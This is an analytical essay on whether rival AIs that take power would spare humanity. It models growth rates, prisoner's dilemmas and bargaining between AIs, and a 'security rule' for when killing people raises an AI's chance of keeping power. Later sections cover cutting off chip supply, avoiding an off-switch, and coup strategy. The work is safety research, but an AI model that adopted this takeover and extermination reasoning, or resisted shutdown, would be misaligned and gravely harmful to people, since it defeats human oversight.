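The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares sources of energy. With wartime staffing, an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels grows at 0.58 a year, assuming that oil and gas come to require five times as much capital to extract. The rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. An AI that gave up fossil fuels to protect the climate would therefore grow 14% to 22% more slowly than a rival that did not. By the time the rival's industry had doubled six times, the AI would have 39% to 56% as much.

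That is a far greater loss than a billionth, but several things would reduce it. Binder's calculation uses costs projected for 2030, and better batteries or reactors would narrow the gap. Oil would largely run out by the time the economy quadrupled, so the rival would have to rely on coal and gas or switch as well. And an AI that wanted only to keep people alive could burn a lot of coal before the climate killed everyone.

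Maintaining people's present living standards may slow growth much less. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, consumption never falls below today's level, and growth is still fast. The small size of the industries that make machines and metal limits growth at first. With wartime staffing and no construction delays, reinvesting more than about 70% of output does not make growth any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for parts, as far as possible without lowering living standards, saves a few months at most, because much of what could be spared is housing, which is of little use for making factories.

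Letting people grow richer along with the economy slows growth more. If 30% of output goes into new capital and people consume the rest, energy supply doubles after 3.8 years and again after 6.6. If people's consumption stays at today's level and all other output goes into growth, the two doublings come after 2.4 and 3.8 years.

For a while, humans might be worth keeping for their work. Binder considers an economy in which machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks. People freed from those 19 could all move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. An AI that killed everyone before then would lose a workforce it still depended on, so it would gain nothing by hurrying until its machines could do every task.

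### Whether competitors could hold back

Binder also argues that nobody could hold back growth for long. If one US state banned the robots, the factories and their profits would go to the next state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both gave them up, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the machines, and any country that allowed them would become far richer within a few years. Binder concludes that "someone would say yes." He adds that because output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

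A slower rate of investment would have a similar effect. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start out equal, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. The countries differ only in how much they let people consume, and sparing humans might involve, among other things, letting them consume.

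Binder writes about governments and companies, but the argument does not depend on who owns the factories. When a reader of the series asked who would buy all the goods if output doubled every month, another reader replied under *The AI Industrial Explosion* that people's demand need not matter. The second reader gave the example of someone building automated factories on an alien planet, who can double them whether or not the native animals want the products. If the animals are sitting on useful resources, the builder can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and economic output grows in every case.

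The argument assumes that a country which says yes can get the chips, machines and energy it needs, and that the others will not stop it by force. Where a few actors control an essential input, they may be able to hold everyone back, but they would first have to agree to do so. The forecast also depends on full automation. A forum user who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), thought Binder's analyses established that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

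### Whether the gap would close again

Countries that fell behind have often caught up. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies others had already developed. If an AI that paused could copy its rival's designs, part of its loss would be temporary.

Forethought asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output. If growth is hyperbolic and every economy is self-contained, the largest economy pulls away from each of the others. But if countries trade, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. To pull away from the rest of the world combined, a country would need more than half of world output. That is possible, since Britain's share grew eightfold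 during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. It could then cut itself off from foreign suppliers and still pull ahead, even if its output fell steeply for a time.

Forethought found copying the most convincing objection. Competitors can learn from a product by using it or taking it apart, and spies and hackers are hard to keep out. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the leading country, so its companies would profit from putting their AI to work abroad, and the new machines would end up there. Forethought tentatively concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

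An AI might find that effort easier than a country would. Forethought expects a company to be better coordinated than a country and less likely to make trades that help its rivals, and an AI with a single set of goals might be better coordinated still. But a company starts much smaller. A company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before rivals caught up would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world's, worth about $400 trillion. Forethought at first thought this unlikely, but later considered it more plausible because AI might by then have improved well beyond human level.

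Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled the conditions under which a lead closes by itself. The model tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one: in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. Where investment adjusts slowly, it also tracks a gap in capital. When hardware is plentiful, and after any initial head start has faded, the gap in quality, x, and the gap in use, z, change as follows (the letters for the constants are simplified here):

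dx/dt = px + rz

dz/dt = sx + qz

The constants p and q are negative if a lead fades as the follower copies it, and positive if a lead helps the leader extend it. The constants r and s measure how much wider use improves the technology and how much better technology widens its use. Both gaps close if p + q is negative and pq is greater than rs, which means that copying outweighs the feedback between quality and use. Otherwise, even a small lead grows, and this can happen even when neither gap would grow by itself.

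Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39% to 62%, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. Whether the follower caught up depended mainly on the feedbacks. If the same holds for AIs, the feedbacks may allow an AI that pauses for humans to recover from a long pause, or prevent it from ever recovering from a short one.

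The percentages are weak evidence of what is likely, because they depend on how Sytsma chose p. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about five runs out of eight the lead in technology reinforced itself from the start. These runs made up 96% of those that ended in a hundredfold gap. The model also lets gaps grow without limit, and Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some runaway leads would level off at a large size.

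Sytsma tested late recovery by letting the follower slow the leader's research and hardware supply once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version of this response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs where technological advances did not speed up further advances, but in only 12% of the runs where they did.

Even when gaps close, they may close too slowly. In Sytsma's model, p = −0.14 means that a technology gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. At that rate, a twofold lead would shrink to 1.4-fold in five years, while industries that doubled yearly would grow 32-fold.

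### Bottlenecks

Other critics doubt that growth will become fast enough for short delays to matter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, so each advance takes more research than the last. This seems to undercut forecasts in which research speeds up further research, though the economists Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth can still accelerate if the returns to research diminish slowly enough.

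Binder answers that his calculation assumes no research at all. This reply works if industry doubles yearly, which needs only more copies of existing machines, but not if it doubles monthly or weekly, which depends on new technology. Falling research productivity therefore counts most against the scenarios in which a month's pause would ruin an AI.

Particular inputs could also run short. Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, because chipmaking is very complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs. But he had not investigated them in detail, and he acknowledged that his broad industry categories might hide the problem. Raw materials seem less of an obstacle. Mining is about 1% of output, so even much costlier metals would slow growth only a little.

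A bottleneck that slowed every AI equally would lengthen T for all of them, so an AI that paused would fall less far behind its rivals. But if one AI controlled the scarce input, the bottleneck could put a paused rival further behind, and that rival might never get enough of the input to catch up.

### What happens when growth reaches a limit

No industry can keep doubling for ever, and a limit can either cancel an AI's loss or make it permanent.

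If each AI has its own territory, one that pauses for a month fills its territory a month later than its rival but keeps its whole share. If both draw on a common stock and keep whatever they take first, their shares become permanent when the stock runs out. If industries doubled monthly, an AI that paused for a month would be half its rival's size and end up with a third of the stock.

Forethought describes the same contrast between countries. The leader stops growing once it reaches the limits of technology, and the others catch up. But a country might claim 90% of the Solar System's resources while it produces 90% of world output. Its temporary lead would then become permanent, because whatever the others later achieved on Earth would hardly matter by comparison.

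The Sun is the largest shared resource within reach, and an AI could capture its energy with a Dyson swarm. In Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model, the swarm doubles every seven months on average. At that rate, an AI that started a month late would have a swarm about 10% smaller than its rival's, and one that started a year late would have less than a third as much. An AI that started four years late would need over a hundred times its rival's starting equipment to draw level. The leader might also be able to place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rival's.

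Such a long gap would probably never open. Anyone able to build self-copying factories in space could presumably build them on Earth too, and would already be racing to expand there. With industry doubling every few months, waiting a year would be ruinous, so no competitor would wait. A competitor is therefore less likely to take the Sun merely by starting early. An AI that did stop for the sake of humans would also be giving its rivals a lead that they would never give each other.

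Beyond the Solar System, the size of an AI's industry may matter less than when its probes leave. If two AIs send equally fast probes from the same star, the one that launches a month earlier reaches every galaxy a month earlier. Forethought leaves open whether the first to arrive in space could take everything. If it could, an AI that launched later because it had spared humans might lose every galaxy its rival's probes could reach, even if their industries were almost the same size. If the two had divided the galaxies beforehand and kept to the division, the later AI would lose only the few galaxies that moved out of reach during its delay.

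## Game theory: whether rival AIs would be forced to stop sparing humans

An AI that slows down to spare humans loses share only to rivals that do not slow down, so whether competition would force AIs to stop sparing humans depends on whether they could all agree to slow down and then keep to the agreement.

### A game between two AIs

Suppose that two AIs own equal industries, that both industries double every month, and that Earth stays livable only if both AIs pause for a month, because either could ruin the climate alone. Both would like humans to live. Each would give up a share w of everything the two are competing for to make that happen. (Here w is a share of the total, not of one AI's own resources.) If the lead that an AI gains by racing lasts, the outcomes for either AI are:

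| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI pauses** | Half of everything, and humans live (worth ½ + w) | A third, and humans die (worth ⅓) |
| **The AI races** | Two-thirds, and humans die (worth ⅔) | Half, and humans die (worth ½) |

If both pause, each also loses about one part in 120 billion of the total to the expansion of the universe. What the AIs do depends on how w compares with that figure and with one sixth, the extra share that an AI gains by racing while its rival pauses:

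- If w is below one part in 120 billion, both prefer to race, and they have nothing to agree on.
- If w is between one part in 120 billion and one sixth, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.
- If w is above one sixth, the game is a coordination game. Each AI prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race.

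An AI that cares slightly about humans is in a prisoner's dilemma. To escape it without an agreement, the AI would have to be willing to give up a quarter of what it could win by racing alone. Slower growth lowers this threshold, but not by enough to help much. If industries doubled yearly, the threshold would be 1.4%, which is still over a billion times the absolute cost of sparing humans. If they doubled weekly, it would be 45%.

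The temptation to race grows with the number of rivals. With ten equal AIs whose industries double monthly, one that raced alone would raise its share from a tenth to two elevenths. It would hold back only if it were willing to give up at least 45% of that larger share for human survival, compared with 25% when there are two AIs.

The result also depends on Earth being shared. If each AI could protect the half of humanity in its own territory, whatever its rival did, pausing alone would save half of all people. An AI would do so without an agreement if half of w exceeded one sixth, which means it would have to care twice as much.

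### How an agreement changes the cost

If the two AIs can make a binding agreement to pause, neither loses share to the other, so the relative loss is zero and each bears only the absolute loss of one part in 120 billion. This is the loss the optimists assume, and an AI with even a very slight concern for humans would accept it.

Only one of the AIs needs to care about sparing humans. If its rival were indifferent, it could compensate the rival for the delay, and its total loss would be one part in 60 billion. The AIs could also agree in advance on how to divide space, without limiting growth. Neither would then gain territory by racing on Earth. But an AI that had doubled its industry in the meantime might be strong enough to break the agreement.

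Without a binding agreement, the AIs could watch each other and resume growing as soon as one of them cheated. The cheat would then gain only from its growth before its rival noticed. With monthly doubling, if cheating took a day to discover, each AI would keep its word as long as w was above about 0.6%. If it took a minute, the threshold would fall to four parts in a million. But an AI with a w of one billionth would cheat unless its rival could react within about 15 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel about 4,500 kilometres. AIs with such weak concern would need a way to make cheats give back more than they had gained.

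### Why bargains fail

Political scientists have long studied why rivals fail to reach agreements that would leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states would fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. In his example, two people can split $100 or fight over it. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 on average to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

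More generally, let p be the chance that side A wins a war against side B, and let a and b be what A and B would each lose by fighting, win or lose, as a share of the stakes. If neither side likes gambling, both prefer any settlement that gives A between p − a and p + b to war. This range always exists because war always involves some losses. Fearon found two convincing reasons why states might still fail to reach such a settlement: they have private information and reason to misrepresent it, and they cannot always commit to keeping a bargain. Both problems could also defeat an agreement to spare humans.

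**Hidden strength.** Before the 1904 war, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than Russia realised. It could not prove this without giving away how it planned to win, so Russia refused to compromise. An AI with a new weapon or a faster factory design would have the same difficulty. Showing the design would help it negotiate better terms, but would also let its rival copy or counter it.

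The AIs might find it easier to verify a pause than to measure each other's strength. An industry large enough to endanger the climate gives off over 10¹⁵ watts of heat, which nobody could hide from a satellite. Research, or a small factory on an asteroid, would be much harder to detect. An agreement that limited only heat on Earth would be fairly easy to verify, but it would leave each AI uncertain about what the other was doing elsewhere.

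Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The threat of later retaliation does not help, because the victim would be dead. Suppose A wins with probability f when it strikes first and s when it strikes second. No peaceful settlement can hold if f − s is greater than a + b, the two sides' combined losses from war as a share of what they are fighting over. For an AI that would win 70% of the time by striking first and 30% by striking second, no settlement could hold unless war would destroy at least 40% of what was at stake.

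Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been this large. He thought they mostly narrowed the range of possible bargains and made other disputes more dangerous. Even in July 1914, Europe's leaders did not reason that one side would have to attack whatever happened. They had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. AIs would have no such history, and their weapons might change from month to month.

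**Shifting power.** A declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect the rising state to attack. In Fearon's model, the rising side's chance of victory goes from p₁ to p₂, and both sides value each later period at a fraction δ of the one before. The declining side, for which war has a one-off cost c, attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

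For patient rivals, δ is close to one and the right-hand side is close to zero. If δ is 0.99 and war destroys a tenth of the long-run value of the stakes, a rise in one side's chance of victory from 50% to 51% is enough to cause an attack. The model somewhat exaggerates the danger because it assumes the rising side makes every demand. But if an AI's chance of victory matched its share of industry, pausing alone for a month would reduce that chance from a half to a third. An AI in that position might prefer fighting to pausing. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

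A pause that binds both AIs does not shift the balance if they were growing equally fast. If one was growing faster, the pause postpones its rise, so it has more reason to refuse, and its rival has a reason to make the pause last. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers used to do this by letting their rivals gain territory too. A fast-growing AI could likewise hand over some of its factories, if its rival had no reason to fear they were sabotaged.

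An agreement also has to cover AIs that do not yet exist. If the signatories stopped growing, a new AI that started with a thousandth of their industry and doubled it every week would catch up in ten weeks. After a month it would have only about 2% of their industry, so a short pause would be fairly safe, but a lasting limit on industry would be safe only if the signatories could find new AIs early and stop them.

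The AIs might also want incompatible things from Earth. For example, one might want to turn it into a data centre while another wants people to live there. Fearon did not think that indivisible stakes explained many wars, because one side can usually compensate the other or they can draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that such disputes are really commitment problems. Here the compensation could come from the rest of the Solar System, which is worth far more than Earth to nearly any AI, so the difficulty would be ensuring that the promised resources were handed over.

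### Whether AIs would bargain better than states

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to the period before advanced AI exists, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. Once AIs do the bargaining themselves, they may have means of commitment that no government has, because they can show each other their code.

Suppose each AI delegates its dealings with the other to a program that pauses if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. Two such programs will both pause. An AI that secretly replaced its program with one that always raced would gain nothing, because its rival's program would detect the difference and race too. Each AI's best choice is therefore to keep the rule, even if it cares about humans only slightly more than the absolute cost. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information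 Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, notes that earlier work had shown how mutually transparent programs can resolve prisoner's dilemmas of this kind. That work mostly assumed that the players had no private information, and the paper aims to extend it to cases where they do.

The hardest step is proving that the code an AI shows is the code that controls its factories, since it could show one program and run another. Two AIs might address this problem by jointly building a third system, watching every stage of the work, and giving it enough force to punish either of them. But during construction, each would have to let its rival near its own machines, and the first to do so might be open to attack.

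Rival AIs might also have little time to negotiate, since an industry that doubled weekly would reach the heat limit in about six weeks. Superintelligent negotiators would think much faster than human diplomats, but they might still have to build and test inspection equipment in the physical world.

Better bargaining among AIs would not necessarily help humans. Humans cannot show their source code, might be unable to check what the AIs showed them, and would soon have little to trade. AIs that could trust one another might agree to take everything humans own and divide it. But even a settlement that excluded humans would remove the pressure to race, and the AIs could then spare humans using a billionth of their resources or less. Excluding humans would be fatal only if none of the AIs in the negotiations cared about them, or if those that did were too weak to get their way.

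### Threats against humans

An AI that wants humans alive gives its rivals something to threaten. An indifferent rival could demand far more than compensation for its delay. It could ask for as much as w, the most the caring AI would give, and threaten to ruin Earth if it got less. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that the credible promises that make an agreement stable also make threats more effective.

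Hidden information makes such bargaining dangerous. Suppose the rival believes that w is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. A demand of just under 0.01% always succeeds. A demand of just under 1% succeeds half the time, so it yields about 0.5% on average. The rival will therefore make the larger demand, and half the time the caring AI will refuse and people will die, although both AIs would have accepted the smaller amount. The caring AI could say that its concern is weak, but it would say the same if its concern were strong. In Fearon's model of take-it-or-leave-it demands, such statements change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

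The danger grows with how much the AI cares about humans. An AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources for them is hardly worth threatening. One that fully shared human values might give up much of what it had, which would make it the most attractive target. It could try to protect itself by committing never to give in, so that rivals would have nothing to gain from making threats. But if a rival had already committed to carrying out its threats, people would die anyway. An AI might even alter its own goals so that nobody could pressure it by threatening humans, but it would then have no reason to protect them from anything else.

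### Selection among many AIs

If there are many AIs, those that protect humans may end up with a small share of industry, even if nearly all AIs want to protect humans at the start. Suppose that protectors own 99% of all industry and grow a fifth more slowly than the rest because they protect humans. By the time the others have doubled 44 times, roughly the increase from the world's present energy use to the Sun's whole output, the protectors own 18%. If protecting humans slowed their growth by only a billionth, they would still own 99%.

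The minority of AIs that do not protect humans could make Earth unlivable long before selection had gone that far. Starting with 1% of today's industry, they would reach the heat limit by themselves after 12 or 13 doublings. If the protectors had kept growing by moving into space, they would still own about 95% of industry at that point. The protectors could probably have stopped the minority easily, but only if they had agreed to share the work and started early.

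Over longer periods, selection might matter more. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists spreading from star to star. He assumed that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, that colonists have diverse values and each colony decides for itself, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to shape the frontier. The first colonists to reach a system keep it. Those who use resources for anything except spreading fall behind, until everyone at the front travels at the highest average speed they can sustain. Their colonies grow enormously and use that growth to launch more seeds, but on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another. *The Great Filter* makes the argument more briefly, saying that colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long "become outnumbered by others".

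Hanson's result could be bad news for anyone hoping that AIs will set resources aside for humans, but only if the handicap is large or there are a great many generations. If protecting humans reduces a lineage's growth by one billionth in each generation, its numbers relative to its rivals' halve after about 700 million generations. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of ten light years takes about 10,000 generations. Reaching the edge of the accessible universe in jumps of a million light years from galaxy to galaxy takes fewer than 17,000 more. By then, the lineage's numbers would have fallen by about three parts in 100,000 relative to its rivals'. The same handicap would cut the lineage to about a fifth of its rivals' numbers only if stars lay ten light years apart over the whole distance.

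Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, also thought that evolutionary pressure would be weaker if probes flew directly between galaxies, because there would be few generations. And sparing the people on Earth delays the first launch, but after that it doesn't handicap colonists a billion light years away.

Sandberg's own result is more worrying for an AI that starts slightly behind. He considered two groups that set out from the same place and can see each other's plans. The group with more resources sends identical probes to the same targets slightly faster and arrives first everywhere. At 87% of the speed of light, and ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe given a billionth more energy reaches a galaxy a billion light years away about ten weeks earlier. So in principle, an AI that gave up a billionth of its resources for humans could lose every galaxy that both sides wanted.

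In practice, such a tiny difference would probably not decide the outcome. Dust and accidents would also affect arrival times, and the weaker side could concentrate its energy on a few secret targets. Collisions with dust also limit how fast a probe can safely go. Once both sides reached that limit, extra energy would no longer help, and Sandberg expected the result to become a gamble. Even a probe that leaves a month late can make up the time over a billion light years by flying one part in 12 billion faster.

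If the AIs agreed before launch on how to divide the galaxies, the problem would disappear. According to Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the kinds of colonist that prevail depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". Digital copies can check themselves for errors, so the probes' descendants might keep to the agreement for far longer than living things would. Selection is therefore a serious threat to humans mainly if the AIs fail to agree while they are all still in one place.

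### One AI or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humans would be safer with several superintelligences than with a single one in control, even though sparing humans puts an AI at a relative disadvantage only if it has rivals. They use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future.

In the paper's thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and humans may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The paper acknowledges that lasting war between AIs could reverse the conclusion that humans are better off if many survive, because humanity could become a "civilian casualty".

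The restraint game suggests that whether the optimist or the pessimist about many AIs is right depends on whether the AIs can make binding agreements. If they can't, having 10% of them on humanity's side is not enough, because any of the other 90% could ruin Earth. If they can, 10% is far more than enough, because the friendly AIs need only compensate the others for a minute loss. Even a small group would probably include a friendly AI. If each of 20 AIs had an independent 10% chance of being friendly, the probability of at least one would be 88%, though AIs trained in similar ways would tend to have similar values, which would lower that probability. Having many AIs is therefore safer than having one if they are more likely to reach an agreement that covers humans than a single AI is to care about humans at all.

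Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also modelled which outcome is likelier. The first powerful AI tries to disable all potential rivals before they can defend themselves. It succeeds if:

attack time < lag + defence time

Here the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. If the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, a single AI is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. The paper's provisional view is that an attack would probably take less time than either the lag or a defence, which favours a single winner. This is partly because an attacker with modest resources needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed in a computer system. The model leaves out deals between the AIs and assumes that the leader wants to attack as soon as it can.

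A quick victory by one AI or a stable peace among rivals would remove the competitive disadvantage of sparing humans. Humans would be in the most danger if several AIs survived, none could defeat the others quickly, and they did not trust one another enough to stop racing.

### Whether AIs would keep property law

Several powerful AIs might protect humans without caring about them, by continuing to respect property. None of them could be sure of staying among the strongest. If they took everything humans owned because humans had become weak, any of them might be next. Newer AIs will make today's obsolete, so an AI has some reason to support laws that protect the obsolete. Similarly, most countries do not confiscate the wealth of people over 80, who are outnumbered and mostly no longer work, and younger people expect to grow old under the same laws.

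Under such laws, humans could live on income from land, shares and pensions after their labour had lost its value. A very small fraction of all resources would be plenty. If humans together owned a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, each person would have about a quarter of the energy the whole world uses now.

The argument works best when many AIs have similar power and expect to keep dealing with one another. Each then obeys the law because it expects the others to punish theft, which makes obedience a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. An AI that grew stronger than all the others combined would no longer need the law's protection.

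AIs could also respect the property of every AI, including obsolete ones, and still take what belongs to humans. Humans would be safe only if the AIs believed that taking human property would weaken the protection of their own. They might well believe this soon after a transition in which human courts and companies had written most of the contracts that AIs relied on. They would have less reason to believe it once they had their own contracts and means of enforcement, especially if they could read one another's code and make separate promises to each partner.

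Owning property also does not guarantee humans a livable planet. Waste heat and the loss of farmland to solar panels could kill people even if no one stole from them. Property law would keep people alive only if it also limited heat and pollution, or if humans were rich enough to outbid machines for food and shelter. Limits on heat would bring back the prisoner's dilemma, because each AI would gain by exceeding its limit while the others kept to theirs.

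## Takeover: the trade between sparing humans and keeping power

Before AIs can divide up space or settle on property law, at least one of them has to take power from humans and keep it. During that period, an AI that spares humans may give up some of its own security as well as resources. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt writes that an extremely slight concern for humans could stop an AI's industry from killing most of them, but would probably do little to prevent deaths if killing people helped the AI win or stay in power.

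### The security rule

Suppose that an AI would gain and keep power with probability p if it spared humans, and with probability p + x if it killed them. Count everything it would then control as 1, and let v be the value it places on human survival as a share of that prize. If it cares about human survival only in futures where it holds power, then:

value of sparing humans = p(1 + v)

value of killing them = p + x

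The AI does better by sparing humans only if v is greater than x/p.

If p is close to 1 and v is one billionth, the AI kills people whenever doing so raises its chance of keeping power by more than one in a billion. Almost any gain in security would be larger than that. If v is one thousandth, the AI spares people when killing them would raise that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

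A weaker AI needs a stronger concern for people, v, to resist the same gain from killing them. If killing them adds one percentage point to the AI's chance of keeping power, an AI with a 95% chance needs a v of just over 1% to spare them, while an AI with a 5% chance needs a v of over 20%.

The rule changes if the AI also wants humans to live in futures where it loses, and if a failed attempt to kill them would leave them alive. The threshold is then x/(p + x). For small gains, this is almost the same as the original threshold. For an AI that could raise its chances of winning from 20% to 50%, the threshold falls from 150% of the prize to 60%, still far more than a slight concern.

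These losses reduce the AI's chance of keeping power, whereas the optimists' billionth is a share of resources. An AI that loses power loses everything, and one percentage point of added risk is ten million times a billionth. The difference between the two kinds of loss is greatest for an AI with modest wants. If it had no use for more than one galaxy, it wouldn't mind giving up half the reachable universe, but it would still mind losing power.

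Two considerations favour humans. First, x measures only how much killing people adds to the AI's best alternative, which might be to disarm, watch or confine them. Second, the rule assumes that the AI maximises its security. An AI might instead want only a security margin, meaning a chance of keeping power that is some amount higher than it needs to feel safe. Once it had that margin, it could ignore further gains.

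### What an AI might gain by killing people

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the risk of conflict is greatest when AIs are neither weak nor overwhelmingly strong. Humans can reliably control a weak AI, and an overwhelmingly strong one could defeat humanity whenever it chose. An AI in the wide range between these extremes has some chance of escaping human control but could lose everything by trying.

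Salib and Goldstein model this range as a game in which humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. Each side gets 3,000 if both ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack although both would prefer peace. The figures are arbitrary, but their ranking depends on several assumptions, including that attacking is better than defending. They acknowledge that other games might fit the situation.

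They also explain why an attack would aim at total victory. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid being switched off would face reprisals from a much larger group, so it would have to make them impossible. But their definition of an attack includes taking power from humans without killing them. In the model, an AI has a reason to want humans powerless, and x depends on how much safer the AI would be if humans were dead rather than just powerless.

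Killing most people might make an AI much safer if it had few machines of its own and people could still reach the power stations and data centres it ran on. Redwood Research's notes describe an AI that has won only partial power and is still slightly threatened by humans. Exterminating most people could then improve its odds of staying in control. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because it would be harder for them to make success very likely without doing so.

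Soares's argument that humans could build a second superintelligence also applies mainly to this period. The more easily the AI could prevent this by other means, the less it would gain by killing people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that advanced chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. An AI that controlled these companies could cut off the supply of new chips without killing billions of people. Chips already in use would still pose a risk to it, as would better algorithms that needed fewer chips.

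Humans might also strike first. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the theory of preventive war to humans who expect AIs to grow much stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to act before Iraq could build nuclear weapons, and humans might attack an AI for the same reason. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to move sooner. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found a common mechanism behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks, and between humans and AIs, each could set off the other.

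The obvious compromises are hard to reach because they would shift power. If an AI accepted an off-switch, humans could later use the switch to impose whatever terms they liked. If humans let an AI improve itself, they would have less to bargain with afterwards. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident, since those who think of AIs as mere tools may not realise that they could lose. They might then keep fighting when a better-informed opponent would give up, which would raise x.

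### What it might lose

At first, an AI that killed everyone would not survive for long, because people run the power stations and make and install replacement parts. AI Impacts estimates that the processors AIs run on last five to seven years. Much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found this expertise difficult to copy. Until machines can do all of this work, x is negative, and even an AI with no concern for humans does better by keeping at least the necessary workers alive.

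Humans might stay useful for longer than that. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AIs became better than people at every valuable task, the AIs' time might be worth so much that they would gain by leaving less valuable tasks to humans. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of trade on the grounds that an AI could make better use of the resources people live on. His objection is weaker early on, when Earth still feeds people and the AI has no other use for most of the farmland.

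Trade could also remove the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent. With the example figures, an AI gains 2,000 by attacking humans who leave it in peace, so trade under peace would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. A side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, so trade would prevent conflict only if each side trusted the other to prefer peace.

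Mass killing would also alert people who had not yet noticed a takeover, and unite them against it. In a reply to a commenter on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs gain control gradually and then kill most people. He thinks that by the time the killing happened, it made almost no difference to the AIs' prospects. He thinks trying it earlier would only have made the outcome less certain and risked a stronger response, when the AIs could have kept gaining power instead.

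Human coups are some evidence that a takeover need not kill many people. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, studied 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Just under half of all attempts involve deaths, so "nearly bloodless" describes many coups but not all. Greenblatt says that keeping a coup bloodless is often the plotters' best strategy, and expects this to hold for AIs too.

A commenter objected that people who stage coups want a population to rule, while an AI does not. Greenblatt answered that rulers of countries rich in minerals need few of their citizens, but he accepted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a general. The objection is serious, because most plotters also belong to the society they are taking over, have families in it, and need its soldiers to obey them.

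De Bruin's explanation of why some coups are bloodier than others may transfer better to an AI takeover. Coups against military rulers are less violent than coups against civilian dictators. Military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed, and they tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to fight to keep it. Similarly, people might resist an AI less if they could see that they would lose and had good reason to believe that it would spare them. To take advantage of this, an AI would have to convince people that it would still spare them after they had disarmed, which is hard to do.

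Sparing people could also win the AI some human allies, at least for a while. This gives it a reason not to kill the people who cooperate, but only until it has enough machines to replace them.

### Whether resistance makes the outcome all or nothing

So far, x has stood for the gain from killing everyone, but an AI could kill only some people. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve its chances any more than killing 30%. If the AI gained most of its extra security by killing a small number of armed opponents, it might spare everyone else even if it cared about them only modestly.

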